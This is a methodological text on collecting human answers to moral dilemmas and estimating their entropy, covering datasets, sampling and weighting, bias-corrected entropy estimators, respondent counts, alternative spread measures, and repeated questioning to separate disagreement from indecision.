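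The Moral Dilemma Dataset has human answers. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, or 32 per dilemma. Agreement varies widely between dilemmas. In an earlier preprint, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) sort dilemmas into bands by the size of the majority (50–60%, 60–70% and so on) and report that each band has almost the same number of dilemmas. If the final set keeps this balance, its entropies are skewed towards high values, with about three fifths of the dilemmas above 0.72 bits and only a fifth below 0.47.

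A drawback of this dataset is that people judged the original forum posts, while models read rewritten versions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every post to remove the forum's style, so that models could not simply recall it, and Russo and colleagues kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as forum posts. To check the rewrites, they gave the originals to one group and the rewrites to another, and asked both about the narrator, the issue and the disputed action. The two groups' answers agreed 86–92% of the time, so the rewrites mostly kept the facts, but people might still have judged them differently from the originals.

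Scruples draws on the same forum and has two parts, as described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024). The first has 32,000 anecdotes with readers' verdicts in five classes: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. The second has 10,000 pairs of unrelated actions, and Mechanical Turk workers picked the less ethical action in each pair. One pair compares posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry with a boyfriend for his distrust. The votes split 80/20, which can happen with as few as five votes.

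*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 307 dilemmas adapted from film plots and from descriptions of choices AI systems might face. Five people answered each one.

| Set | Source | Scenarios | Human answers per scenario | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, low-ambiguity | GPT-4 | 687 | 3 votes on whether one action is clearly better | 2 actions |
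| MoralChoice, high-ambiguity | researchers and a language model | 680 | none | 2 actions |
| Sauter and Schirmer's survey | MoralChoice, high-ambiguity | 20, in 4 versions | about 33 per version | 2 actions |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | Reddit, rewritten | 1,618 | 32 | 2 verdicts |
| Scruples, anecdotes | Reddit | 32,000 | varies by post | 5 verdicts |
| Choi and colleagues' dilemmas | film plots and AI scenarios | 307 | 5 | 2 or 4 actions |

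Five answers are too few to measure the entropy of a single scenario. With two options, the only possible results are 0, 0.722 and 0.971 bits, so one dissenter turns a unanimous scenario into a fairly contested one. With 32 answers, a share near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is enough to tell consensus from a close split, but not 60/40 from 50/50. The Moral Dilemma Dataset is therefore usable for rough estimates, and so is Sauter and Schirmer's small survey. Scruples keeps vote counts for its anecdotes, so a researcher can select the ones with many votes. MoralChoice needs a new survey. (The next section covers how many respondents an entropy estimate requires.)

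People also pick an action in Moral Machine, where they decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and in Choices13k, where they choose between gambles. Hu and colleagues included both in SimBench, which accepts only datasets with many participants. But a scenario may still have few answers, since each person may see only a few of the thousands of scenarios. Anyone using these datasets to measure entropy should first count how many different people answered each exact scenario. Choices13k also measures disagreement about risk, which may have little to do with disagreement about right and wrong.

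### Who answers

Sauter and Schirmer's 132 respondents were unpaid volunteers. 71% were aged 18 to 34, and 86% had a European cultural background. A convenience sample like this can show that a change of wording affects people's answers, because similar people answer both versions, but not how contested a scenario is among Europeans in general.

The 31 people in Choi and colleagues' study were aged 19 to 34. They answered in person or with their screens shared so that the researchers could stop them from using ChatGPT and similar tools. Few surveys take this precaution, but it matters for a benchmark like this because respondents who paste in a chatbot's answers would move the "human" distribution towards the model being tested.

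Online communities provide far more answers, about situations that really happened. But readers choose which posts to judge, and they can see earlier verdicts before writing their own. If some of them copy those verdicts, the answers are no longer independent and their entropy will be too low. The results also describe only the people who comment in these communities, and few of them state their age or gender, so a researcher can't easily correct for the makeup of the group.

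A representative sample supports claims about a whole population, such as the adults of a country. Eight of the 20 datasets in SimBench use representative sampling. Even then, some groups respond less than others, and survey researchers correct for this with weights. Each person $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weighted share of option $k$ is

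$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} w_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the option that person $i$ picked.

Suppose 71 of the 100 people who answered the expenses scenario are under 35, compared with 30% of the population. Fifty-seven of these 71 choose to say nothing, as do 13 of the 29 older people, so the unweighted split is 70/30. To match the population, each younger person gets a weight of 0.30/0.71 = 0.42 and each older person 0.70/0.29 = 2.41. This changes the split to 55/45 and the entropy from 0.881 to 0.991.

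Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few people now count for a lot. A common approximation for the effective number of respondents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 55 here. The correction also assumes that the 29 older people in the sample resemble older people outside it. No weight can fix a sample that contains only the older people who enjoy online surveys.

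Estimating response distributions for separate groups requires much larger samples. Hu and colleagues found only five of their datasets large enough, all large surveys, and they split these by one characteristic at a time. Groups defined by two characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 49, would have been too small.

### Which options people see

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of adding two options to two-option dilemmas: a compromise, which keeps something from both sides, and a "reframed" alternative, which changes the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle or another person. Different people answered the two versions. One of the added options was the most popular answer on 60.4% of the dilemmas where people wrote the additions and 62.2% of those where GPT-5 did. In both sets of dilemmas, the compromise was the most popular answer more often than the reframed alternative.

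With five votes spread over four options, two votes can win, so the winner on any one dilemma is uncertain. The added options also had an advantage, because their writers had to make them realistic, ethically defensible and able to ease the conflict. The overall effect is still large, and it is consistent with an older experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose a compromise in at least one version of a war dilemma.

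An extra option can raise or lower the normalised entropy. In the expenses scenario, if people could also speak to the colleague privately, and 90 out of 100 did so while the rest split evenly between the original options, normalised entropy would fall from 0.881 to 0.36. The scenario would have looked contested only because the list left out the answer that nearly everyone preferred. But if 50 people chose to speak privately, 45 of whom would otherwise have said nothing, the split would be 25/25/50 and normalised entropy would rise to 0.95. The ratio between the original two options would change from 70/30 to an even split. A researcher therefore can't work out the two-option distribution by removing the extra option's answers from the three-option results.

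Without an "undecided" option, the 55/45 split on the diaries could come from 100 people with firm views, or from people who mostly have no preference and pick an action at random. Offering "undecided" reveals some of this indecision, but counting it as an ordinary option mixes indecision with disagreement. Suppose 57 people choose one action, 3 choose the other and 40 are undecided. Normalised entropy over the three options is 0.72, although the people who picked an action split 95/5, which gives 0.286. Reporting the undecided share separately avoids this. A later section covers how to detect indecision in people who do pick an action.

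Forum data are of little use here. Russo and colleagues kept only two of the forum's five verdicts. The three they dropped, including "not enough information", made up 1.4% of comments, possibly because readers who can't decide don't comment.

The order of the options can also affect answers, so Choi and colleagues randomised it to prevent any option from gaining from its position. Randomising does not remove the answers that depend on position, however. Suppose 10% of people always pick the first option. With random order, the wallet split would move from 95/5 to about 90/10, and entropy would rise from 0.286 to 0.45 bits. The expenses split would move from 70/30 to 68/32, raising entropy only from 0.881 to 0.904 bits. Position effects therefore distort entropy most in scenarios where people agree. Researchers can check for these effects if they store the order each person saw.

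### Small changes of context

Even with the same people and options, a few added words can change the answers. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each scenario. In one scenario, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The choice in every version is to kill him or refuse. The consequentialist version adds that his death could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, the emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams, and in the relational version the hostages are your family.

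Each of the 132 people saw only one version of each of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the average share who chose the rule-breaking action.

| Version | Share breaking the rule | Shift from the base version | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.568 | – | – |
| Consequentialist | 0.65 | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional | 0.67 | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relational | 0.69 | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

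All three variations made people more willing to break the rule, but the intervals overlap too much to show which had the largest effect. The instructions told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have influenced the order of the effects. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this weakened the consequentialist version, because weighing outcomes takes slower thought, but they did not test other instructions.

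The effect of extra details also varied between scenarios. It was small where nearly everyone already agreed and large when people were under military orders to stand down while civilians were in danger.

A shift of 12 percentage points, about the size of the relational one, can lower entropy, raise it or leave it unchanged. If 57% of people break the rule in the base version, a rise to 69% lowers entropy from 0.986 to 0.893. If 30% break it, a rise to 42% increases entropy from 0.881 to 0.981. If 44% break it, a rise to 56% reverses the majority but doesn't change entropy. A researcher who shortens or rewrites a scenario before giving it to a model therefore can't assume that the human entropy still applies.

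### What to record

- How respondents joined, when they answered, their countries and ages, and whether they could see other people's answers or use AI tools.
- The exact instructions, including whether they ask what people would do or what is right.
- The full text of each scenario as people saw it, and any difference from the text that the model receives.
- The complete list of options, the order that each person saw, and the treatment of "undecided" and skipped answers.
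- Every individual answer with an anonymous label for the person and any weight, so that others can recompute the shares.
- The number of different people who answered each scenario.
- How the researcher selected the scenarios, and how many have low, middle and high entropy.

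## Computing the entropy of human answers

The simplest way to estimate a scenario's entropy is to put the observed share of answers for each option into the entropy formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. The error is negligible for a two-option scenario with 100 answers, but with only five answers it can make a divided population look fairly united.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

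Suppose that 70% of a large population would say nothing in the expenses scenario, and a researcher asks five people at random. The three possible entropies have these probabilities (each row counts splits in either direction):

| Split among the five | Probability | Plug-in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 0.722 |
| 3–2 | 44% | 0.971 |

The average is 0.709 bits, while the population's entropy is 0.881.

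The observed shares are right on average, so the error must come from the entropy formula. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) attributes it to entropy being a concave function, meaning its graph bends downward. If one sample splits 60/40 and another 80/20, the shares average 70/30, but the entropies of 0.971 and 0.722 average 0.846, below the 0.881 of a 70/30 split. Overestimating agreement lowers entropy by more than underestimating it by the same amount raises it.

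The curvature also gives the approximate size of the bias. For an option with true share $p_k$, the term $-p_k \log_2 p_k$ has second derivative $-1/(p_k \ln 2)$, and the observed share has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. Half the product of the two is the average error in that term, $-(1-p_k)/(2n \ln 2)$. Since the shares add up to 1, the errors for all $K$ options add up to

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

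The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. For two options and five respondents, it adds 0.144 bits, which raises the average plug-in estimate from 0.709 to 0.853. With 50 respondents, it adds 0.014 bits, which raises the average from 0.867 to 0.881, correct to three decimal places.

Some versions of the correction, including the one in Hausser and Strimmer (2008), *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, count only the options that somebody picked. A 5–0 result then gets no correction, and the average for the expenses scenario is 0.828. A decision scenario has a known list of options, so a researcher can use the full $K$.

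*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) shows the bias in real data. It compares people's judgments of statements about a text with those about a picture, using five annotators per item. Dropping one of the five lowered the average entropy from 0.468 to 0.430 for texts and from 0.538 to 0.495 for pictures. The difference between the two averages hardly changed (0.070 before and 0.065 after) because both fell by about the same amount.

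For a single scenario, random error matters more than bias. In the expenses example, entropy estimates from five people have a standard deviation of 0.34 bits, twice the bias of 0.17. But averaging over 1,000 such scenarios reduces the random error to about 0.01 without reducing the bias. A model that gave the exact population shares for every scenario would then have an average entropy gap of +0.17 bits and would wrongly appear too undecided.

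### From counts to a reported value

1. Count the answers for each option and divide by the total $n$. In a weighted survey, use the weighted shares, and use the effective number of respondents as $n$ in the later steps.
2. Compute the plug-in entropy.
3. Add $(K-1)/(2n \ln 2)$, where $K$ includes options that nobody picked. If the result is above the maximum, $\log_2 K$, report the maximum.
4. Compute a 95% interval.
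5. Report the estimate, the interval, $n$, $K$ and the correction. For normalised entropy, divide the estimate and both ends of the interval by $\log_2 K$.

The limit in step 3 is only for reporting single scenarios. With five respondents, it would lower the average estimate for the expenses scenario from 0.853 to 0.802, so an average over many scenarios should use the estimates without the limit.

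With two options, the easiest interval starts from the share. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Computing the entropy at each end gives the interval for entropy, except that the upper limit is 1 whenever the interval for the share includes one half. With 100 respondents per scenario, the running example gives:

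| Scenario | Split | Plug-in | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 95/5 | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.15–0.51 |
| Expenses | 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Diaries | 55/45 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.94–1.00 |

The wallet scenario has by far the widest interval, because entropy rises steeply with the first few dissenters. For the same reason, the entropy is uncertain even when a sample is unanimous. If 30 out of 30 people return the wallet, up to 11% of the population might still keep the cash, and the entropy could be as high as 0.51.

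For more than two options, an approximate standard error is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \hat p_k (\log_2 \hat p_k)^2 - \hat H^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat H$ is the plug-in entropy. The four-option expenses scenario, with 100 people split 40/30/20/10, has a plug-in entropy of 1.846, a correction of 0.022 and a standard error of 0.061. The reported value is therefore 1.87 bits, with an interval from 1.75 to 1.99.

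This formula fails near an even split, where it gives a standard error of zero. Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws $n$ answers with replacement from the observed ones and recomputes the entropy each time. The bootstrap can also fail with few respondents, because if they all give the same answer, every resample is unanimous and the interval has zero width.

### Estimators for small samples

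Miller–Madow is the simplest of many corrections. The table shows several estimators' entropy estimates for each possible result from five respondents, and each estimator's average if the population splits as in the running example.

| Estimator | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Average, wallet | Average, expenses | Average, diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | | | | 0.286 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
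| Plug-in | 0 | 0.722 | 0.971 | 0.169 | 0.709 | 0.825 |
| Miller–Madow, $K = 2$ | 0.144 | 0.866 | 1.115 | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.969 |
| Dirichlet prior, $a = 1/2$ | 0.414 | 0.811 | 0.980 | 0.508 | 0.818 | 0.887 |
| Dirichlet prior, $a = 1$ | 0.592 | 0.863 | 0.985 | 0.656 | 0.871 | 0.919 |
| Chao–Shen | 0 | 1.142 | 1.020 | 0.256 | 0.893 | 0.989 |

A Dirichlet prior works like adding $a$ imaginary votes to every option. If $c_k$ people picked option $k$, its estimated share is

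$$\hat p_k = \frac{c_k + a}{n + Ka} .$$

With $a = 1$, five votes to none becomes six to one. This nearly removes the bias for the expenses scenario but more than doubles the entropy of the wallet scenario, because the imaginary votes pull every scenario towards an even split. Hausser and Strimmer point out that statisticians don't agree on the best $a$ and that a bad choice can be worse than no correction.

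The Chao–Shen estimator tries to allow for options that exist but that nobody in the sample picked. It first estimates how much of the population's behaviour the sample covers, from the number of options picked exactly once, $f_1$. It shrinks the observed shares by this coverage, and then divides each term by the chance that the option would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_k \frac{\hat C \hat p_k \log_2 (\hat C \hat p_k)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_k)^n}, \qquad \hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} .$$

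The estimator's averages are close to the truth in all three scenarios, but its individual estimates can be impossibly high. A 4–1 split gets 1.142 bits, which is above both the 1-bit maximum for two options and the estimate for a 3–2 split. This happens because the formula treats an answer that appears only once as evidence of unseen options, even though both options have already appeared.

The NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, deals with a problem that Dirichlet priors have when there are many options. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) explains that any fixed $a$ nearly settles the entropy before the data come in. With 26 options and $a = 1$, for example, the prior expects 4.12 bits out of a possible 4.70. The estimates then vary little between samples, so they look precise even when they are wrong. NSB averages over all values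 of $a$ instead, with weights proportional to

$$K\psi_1(Ka + 1) - \psi_1(a + 1),$$

where $\psi_1$ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. These weights make every entropy between 0 and the maximum about equally likely in advance. The estimator then gives more weight to values of $a$ that fit the observed counts, and a computer has to do the averaging numerically.

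Most tests of these estimators use far more categories than a decision scenario has. Hausser and Strimmer simulated 1,000 categories and samples of 10 to 10,000. Errors were small throughout for Chao–Shen, NSB and their own method, which in effect chooses the number of imaginary votes from the data. Miller–Madow improved little on the plug-in estimate. Arora and colleagues recommend Chao–Shen for very small samples of language data and NSB for larger ones. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample estimator. In its simulations, NSB gave no result in about 6% of trials with ten observations and was unreliable when the sample was small relative to the number of categories.

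The choice of entropy estimator depends on the number of answers per option. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), the plug-in estimate converges on the true entropy only if answers far outnumber options. Fifty answers to a two-option scenario meet this condition, so Miller–Madow is enough. Chao–Shen and NSB are worth the extra effort when a scenario has a dozen or more options and few answers to each. For a short list of options and fewer than about 20 respondents, reporting two estimates, such as plug-in and NSB, is more honest than picking one.

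The choice of estimator can matter a great deal. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest error rate that any model could have when guessing the label of a random annotator. For one text, this limit is 1 minus the share of the most popular label. The paper uses GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per text, and groups its labels into seven classes. The plug-in estimate gave an average limit of 0.258 and an average entropy of 0.713 bits, while NSB gave 0.391 and 1.393 bits. A publicly available classifier had an error rate of 0.388, so it has already reached the limit according to NSB but could still improve a lot according to the plug-in estimate.

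Inoshita also tested both estimators on 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 texts, with three annotators per text and a true limit of 0.261. On average, the plug-in estimate was 0.072 too low and the NSB estimate was 0.064 too high. Their 95% bootstrap intervals were less than 0.03 wide and missed the true value in all 100 datasets. Resampling the texts shows how much the average depends on which texts are in the dataset, but it can't detect an error that affects every text in the same direction. The true value was between the two estimates in every dataset. A third estimator, which learned a prior from all the texts together, had almost no bias, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions that it assumes.

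### How many respondents

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested how many annotators per item a model needs in its training data. The experiment used the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, which have 100 votes on each item. Kohli trained a text classifier, DeBERTa, on distributions from random subsets of the votes, then compared its predictions on other items with the distributions of all 100 votes. Training on 100 votes gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that gain each number of annotators achieved.

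| Annotators per item | Gain in KL divergence | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten annotators gave most of the benefit in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human answers, but entropy correlation needed roughly 20 to 50 to converge. (A later section covers the training methods that Kohli compared.)

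Kohli explains the difference by noting that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on how the remaining votes are split. Another reason is that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, while entropy changes in proportion to it. If the true split is 70/30 and the estimate is 80/20, KL divergence is only 0.04 bits, but entropy is off by 0.16 bits.

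Entropies computed from three votes per item had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropies computed from all 100 votes. The correlation was 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20. If a researcher tested a model against the three-vote entropies, even a model that reproduced the 100-vote entropies perfectly would get an entropy correlation of 0.44.

There are several reasons not to treat 20 to 50 as a general rule:

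- The number comes from training, where errors in individual items partly cancel out over 2,179 items. A test scenario needs an accurate entropy of its own.
- ChaosNLI has three options and items chosen for disagreement, and a different mix would give different thresholds.
- Results varied between models. With 20 annotators, RoBERTa had only 78% of the gain in entropy correlation, and individual training runs of DeBERTa crossed 90% at either 20 or 50.
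- Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training, so a project with only 20 votes per item might achieve less.

The gap between the two measures is better supported than the exact numbers. Kohli found it again in DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90% of the gain in KL divergence but 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. The gap also remained after adding imaginary votes. With ten annotators and $a = 1/K$, the model had 99% of the gain in KL divergence and 87% of the gain in entropy correlation.

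For a benchmark, it is better to base the number of respondents on the precision that each scenario needs. The standard error formula implies that an interval of ±0.1 bits takes about 120 people for a 70/30 split and about 330 for a 95/5 split. Halving the width takes four times as many. Few projects can afford that many respondents for hundreds of scenarios, but many conclusions concern averages across scenarios, which are much more precise.

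The chance error in the measured entropy of a two-option scenario is largest at a split of about 92/8 and shrinks as the split becomes more even. Measuring entropy therefore requires more annotators for scenarios with strong consensus than for those likely to divide people. The reverse is commonly advised, and is suggested in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), but it makes sense for learning what the opposing views are.

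### Comparing groups of unequal size

Because the bias depends on the number of answers, a larger group tends to have higher plug-in entropy than a smaller one with the same views. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *InterSocialBench* when they compared people with language models. Their benchmark has 210 scenarios in which a companion robot must choose what to do at home, from options such as comforting its owner or going to recharge. Each scenario has 11 to 28 valid human choices and up to 16 choices from each of seven models, one for each of 16 personalities described in the prompts.

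For each scenario, Xu and colleagues found the smallest number of answers from any source, between 11 and 16, and reduced every source to that number. Rather than draw one random subset, they computed the average plug-in entropy over all possible subsets. If $c_k$ of $n$ people picked option $k$, the average for subsets of size $m$ is

$$E[\hat H_m] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{c_k}{j}\binom{n-c_k}{m-j}}{\binom{n}{m}} \, \frac{j}{m} \log_2 \frac{j}{m} .$$

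The fraction with the binomial coefficients is the probability that exactly $j$ people in the subset picked option $k$.

If 50 people in one country split 35–15 on the expenses scenario and ten people in another split 7–3, both plug-in entropies are 0.881. But random samples of ten people from the first group have an average entropy of 0.818, so the second group's answers are slightly more spread out than one would expect from ten members of the first. With only ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

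In the robot scenarios, matching sample sizes lowered the average entropy of human answers from 1.77 to 1.72 bits. The models' averages ranged from 0.62 to 1.33 bits before matching and from 0.62 to 1.32 after. Unequal sample sizes therefore explained very little of the gap between humans and models. The matched values are useful only for comparison because they all carry the full bias of a small sample, so they shouldn't replace the corrected estimates of each group's entropy.

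Xu and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling groups of related scenarios, and every model's average stayed below the human average. These intervals show how much the result depends on the scenarios, but not how much it would change with new participants. Each participant answered about 40 scenarios, so one unusual person affects the results for many scenarios. Accounting for this would require resampling people as well, keeping each person's answers together.

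Unequal sample sizes can also create an effect where none exists. If a researcher divides 100 people at random into ten groups of ten, the average plug-in entropy within the groups will be about 0.07 bits lower than for everyone together in the expenses scenario, so group membership would seem to explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues found this kind of error in a study of whether the grammatical gender of nouns is related to the adjectives people use with them. The study measured the relationship as a difference between two entropies. Using NSB instead of the plug-in estimate nearly halved the effect, although it remained statistically significant in five of seven languages.

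### Other measures of spread

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two randomly chosen people give different answers:

$$G = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 .$$

The Gini-Simpson index, which is one minus the sum of the squared answer shares, is 0.095 for the wallet, 0.42 for the expenses and 0.495 for the diaries, with a maximum of 0.5 for two options. Its advantage is that multiplying the plug-in value by $n/(n-1)$ removes the bias completely, for any number of options and as few as two respondents. In the example with five respondents, the average plug-in value is 0.336, and multiplying by 5/4 gives exactly 0.42.

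Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index always rank scenarios in the same order when there are two options, but their rankings can differ when there are more. For example, an even split between two of four options has an entropy of 1 bit and an index of 0.50, while a split of 76/8/8/8 has a higher entropy, 1.18 bits, but a lower index, 0.40. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers, which is also why estimating it requires more respondents. If a benchmark has few answers per scenario, its designers could use the index as the main measure, or at least check that their conclusions hold for both.

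The modal share, the proportion of people who pick the most popular option, is easier to explain to a general reader than entropy. It averaged 51.5% for people in the robot scenarios. But it ignores how everyone else answered, so it is 50% both when people split evenly between two options and when half pick one option and the rest are spread over ten others. It also tends to be too high in small samples. If 70% of a population picks one option and 30% picks another, samples of five people have an average modal share of 75%.

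Variance requires numerical answers. For a two-option scenario coded as 0 and 1, it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers coded 1. This is half the Gini–Simpson index. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that variance can't distinguish a share of 0.2 from one of 0.8. Entropy can't either. Variance is more useful on rating scales because it reflects the distance between answers, which entropy ignores.

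Some researchers ask about dilemmas on ordered scales. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked language models about 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). Suppose two groups of 100 people use such a scale for the diaries, with 1 for burning them and 7 for handing them over:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
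| First group | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Second group | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

In the first group, most people have a weak preference or none. In the second, nearly everyone has a strong preference, and the group is split evenly. Yet both have an entropy of 1.722 bits, because they contain the same four shares, arranged differently. Their Gini–Simpson index (0.66) and modal share (40%) are also equal. The standard deviation does distinguish them, at 0.81 for the first group and 2.83 for the second.

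Polarisation indices detect separate peaks in the ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses one called normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU). It is the largest rise in frequency from one rating to the next, moving outward from the most common rating, divided by the frequency of the most common rating. In the first group, the frequencies never rise moving outward, so the score is 0. In the second group, moving from 1 to 7, the largest rise is from 10 to 40, so the score is 30/40 = 0.75.

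The index does not measure how far apart the peaks are. An even split between 3 and 5 scores 1, the same as an even split between 1 and 7, although the first is a much milder disagreement. An even split between 3 and 4 scores 0. The index therefore works best together with the standard deviation, which measures how far apart the answers are but not whether they form separate groups.

Like entropy, nDFU is unreliable with few respondents, and it is undefined for groups of two. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates of polarisation within groups of annotators improved little beyond about 20 annotators per item. Only two related sets of chatbot conversations in their study had that many annotators, so the threshold may differ for moral dilemmas.

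## Separating disagreement between people from noise and indecision

An even split on the diaries can come from firm views or from indecision. The entropy is 1 bit whether half the people would always burn the diaries and half would always hand them over, or everyone tosses a coin. When each person answers only once, no entropy estimator can distinguish these two populations.

Real answers also include careless clicks and disagreements that arise only because people understood an unclear sentence differently. Kraus and Kroll count both as noise, which they define as unwanted variation that hides the true label. The diaries scenario may have no true label, so a researcher needs a way to separate the causes of variation without relying on one.

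### Between people and within a person

Suppose that each person, if asked the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers, would pick each option with some fixed probability. Each person then has an entropy of their own, which is 0 for someone who always burns the diaries and 1 for someone who tosses a coin. With $Y$ as the answer and $P$ as the person who gives it, the population's entropy splits into two parts:

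$$H(Y) = I(Y;P) + H(Y \mid P) .$$

$H(Y \mid P)$ is the entropy of each person's answers, averaged over people. $I(Y;P)$ is the mutual information between answer and person, which is the average number of bits by which knowing who is answering reduces uncertainty about the answer. The table adds a third population, in which half the people usually burn the diaries and half usually hand them over, but everyone departs from their usual answer one time in ten.

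| Population | Total entropy | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always burn, half always hand over | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone keeps to a usual answer 90% of the time | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |

(The same identity applies to a language model, with prompts in place of people.)

Splitting entropy into a part within each person and a part between people doesn't fully separate good data from bad. Changes of mind and random clicks both add to the entropy within a person. Entropy between people rises when they have different values, but also when they consistently read an unclear sentence in different ways.

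### Asking twice

To estimate the two parts, a researcher has to ask the same people about the same scenario more than once. Let $d$ be the share of people who change their answer between two rounds. Someone who burns the diaries with probability $q$ changes their answer with probability $2q(1-q)$, so $d$ is the average Gini–Simpson index within a person. Subtracting $d$ from the index for the whole population leaves the part due to differences between people. If a scenario splits 50/50 and 20% of people change their answer, the total is 0.5, of which 0.2 is within people and 0.3 is between them.

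Two rounds can't settle the entropy version exactly, but they do give limits. With two options,

$$2d \;\le\; H(Y \mid P) \;\le\; h(q^*), \qquad 2q^*(1-q^*) = d ,$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a two-option split. The lower limit applies if some people toss a coin and everyone else never wavers. The upper limit applies if everyone wavers equally. At $d = 0.2$, the limits are 0.40 and 0.51 bits. The plug-in estimate would be badly wrong here. It gives 1 bit to each person who changed their answer and 0 to everyone else, so it averages only 0.20.

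This calculation assumes the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes $d$ too low. A longer gap between rounds makes them less likely to remember it but gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons.

Swapping the order of the options in the second round reveals which people pick by position. Someone who always chooses the first option looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but changes their answer every time it is swapped. A careful study would use both kinds of repeat and measure how much position matters by comparing the rates of changed answers. If $a$ is the probability that a person burns the diaries when that option comes first, and $b$ the probability when it comes second, the rate is higher with swapped repeats by the average of $(a-b)^2$ across people.

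### Inconsistent answers to ten dilemmas

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,789 adults in the United States for *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* and kept 1,649 after exclusions. Each person read ten scenarios and chose the better of two possible responses from an AI assistant in each. Each scenario set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. After a short break for a check question, people answered the same ten scenarios again in a different order, with the options reversed.

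| Scenario | Majority among consistent people | Inconsistent people |
|---|---|---|
| Student paper on racial achievement gaps | include contested studies, 56.5% | 26.7% |
| Drone for disaster relief | optimise it as requested, 54.8% | 21.5% |
| Stopping antidepressants without a doctor | withhold the schedule, 57.3% | 19.8% |
| Claim that a drug company hid side effects | present all the evidence, 53.2% | 18.9% |
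| Satire that uses male stereotypes | write it as conceived, 74.4% | 17.9% |
| Choice of building contractor | recommend the best bid, 52.2% | 17.8% |
| Loan approvals in poorer areas | keep the risk thresholds, 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Giving up chemotherapy | state the evidence first, 61.8% | 16.2% |
| Feedback on a weak novel | say it isn't ready, 71.6% | 15.3% |
| Resignation letter after a bad day | talk it through first, 64.1% | 11.5% |

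The size of the majority is a poor guide to how settled each person's answer is. People are inconsistent at nearly the same rate on the satire and contractor scenarios, but those who answer consistently split 74/26 on one and 52/48 on the other.

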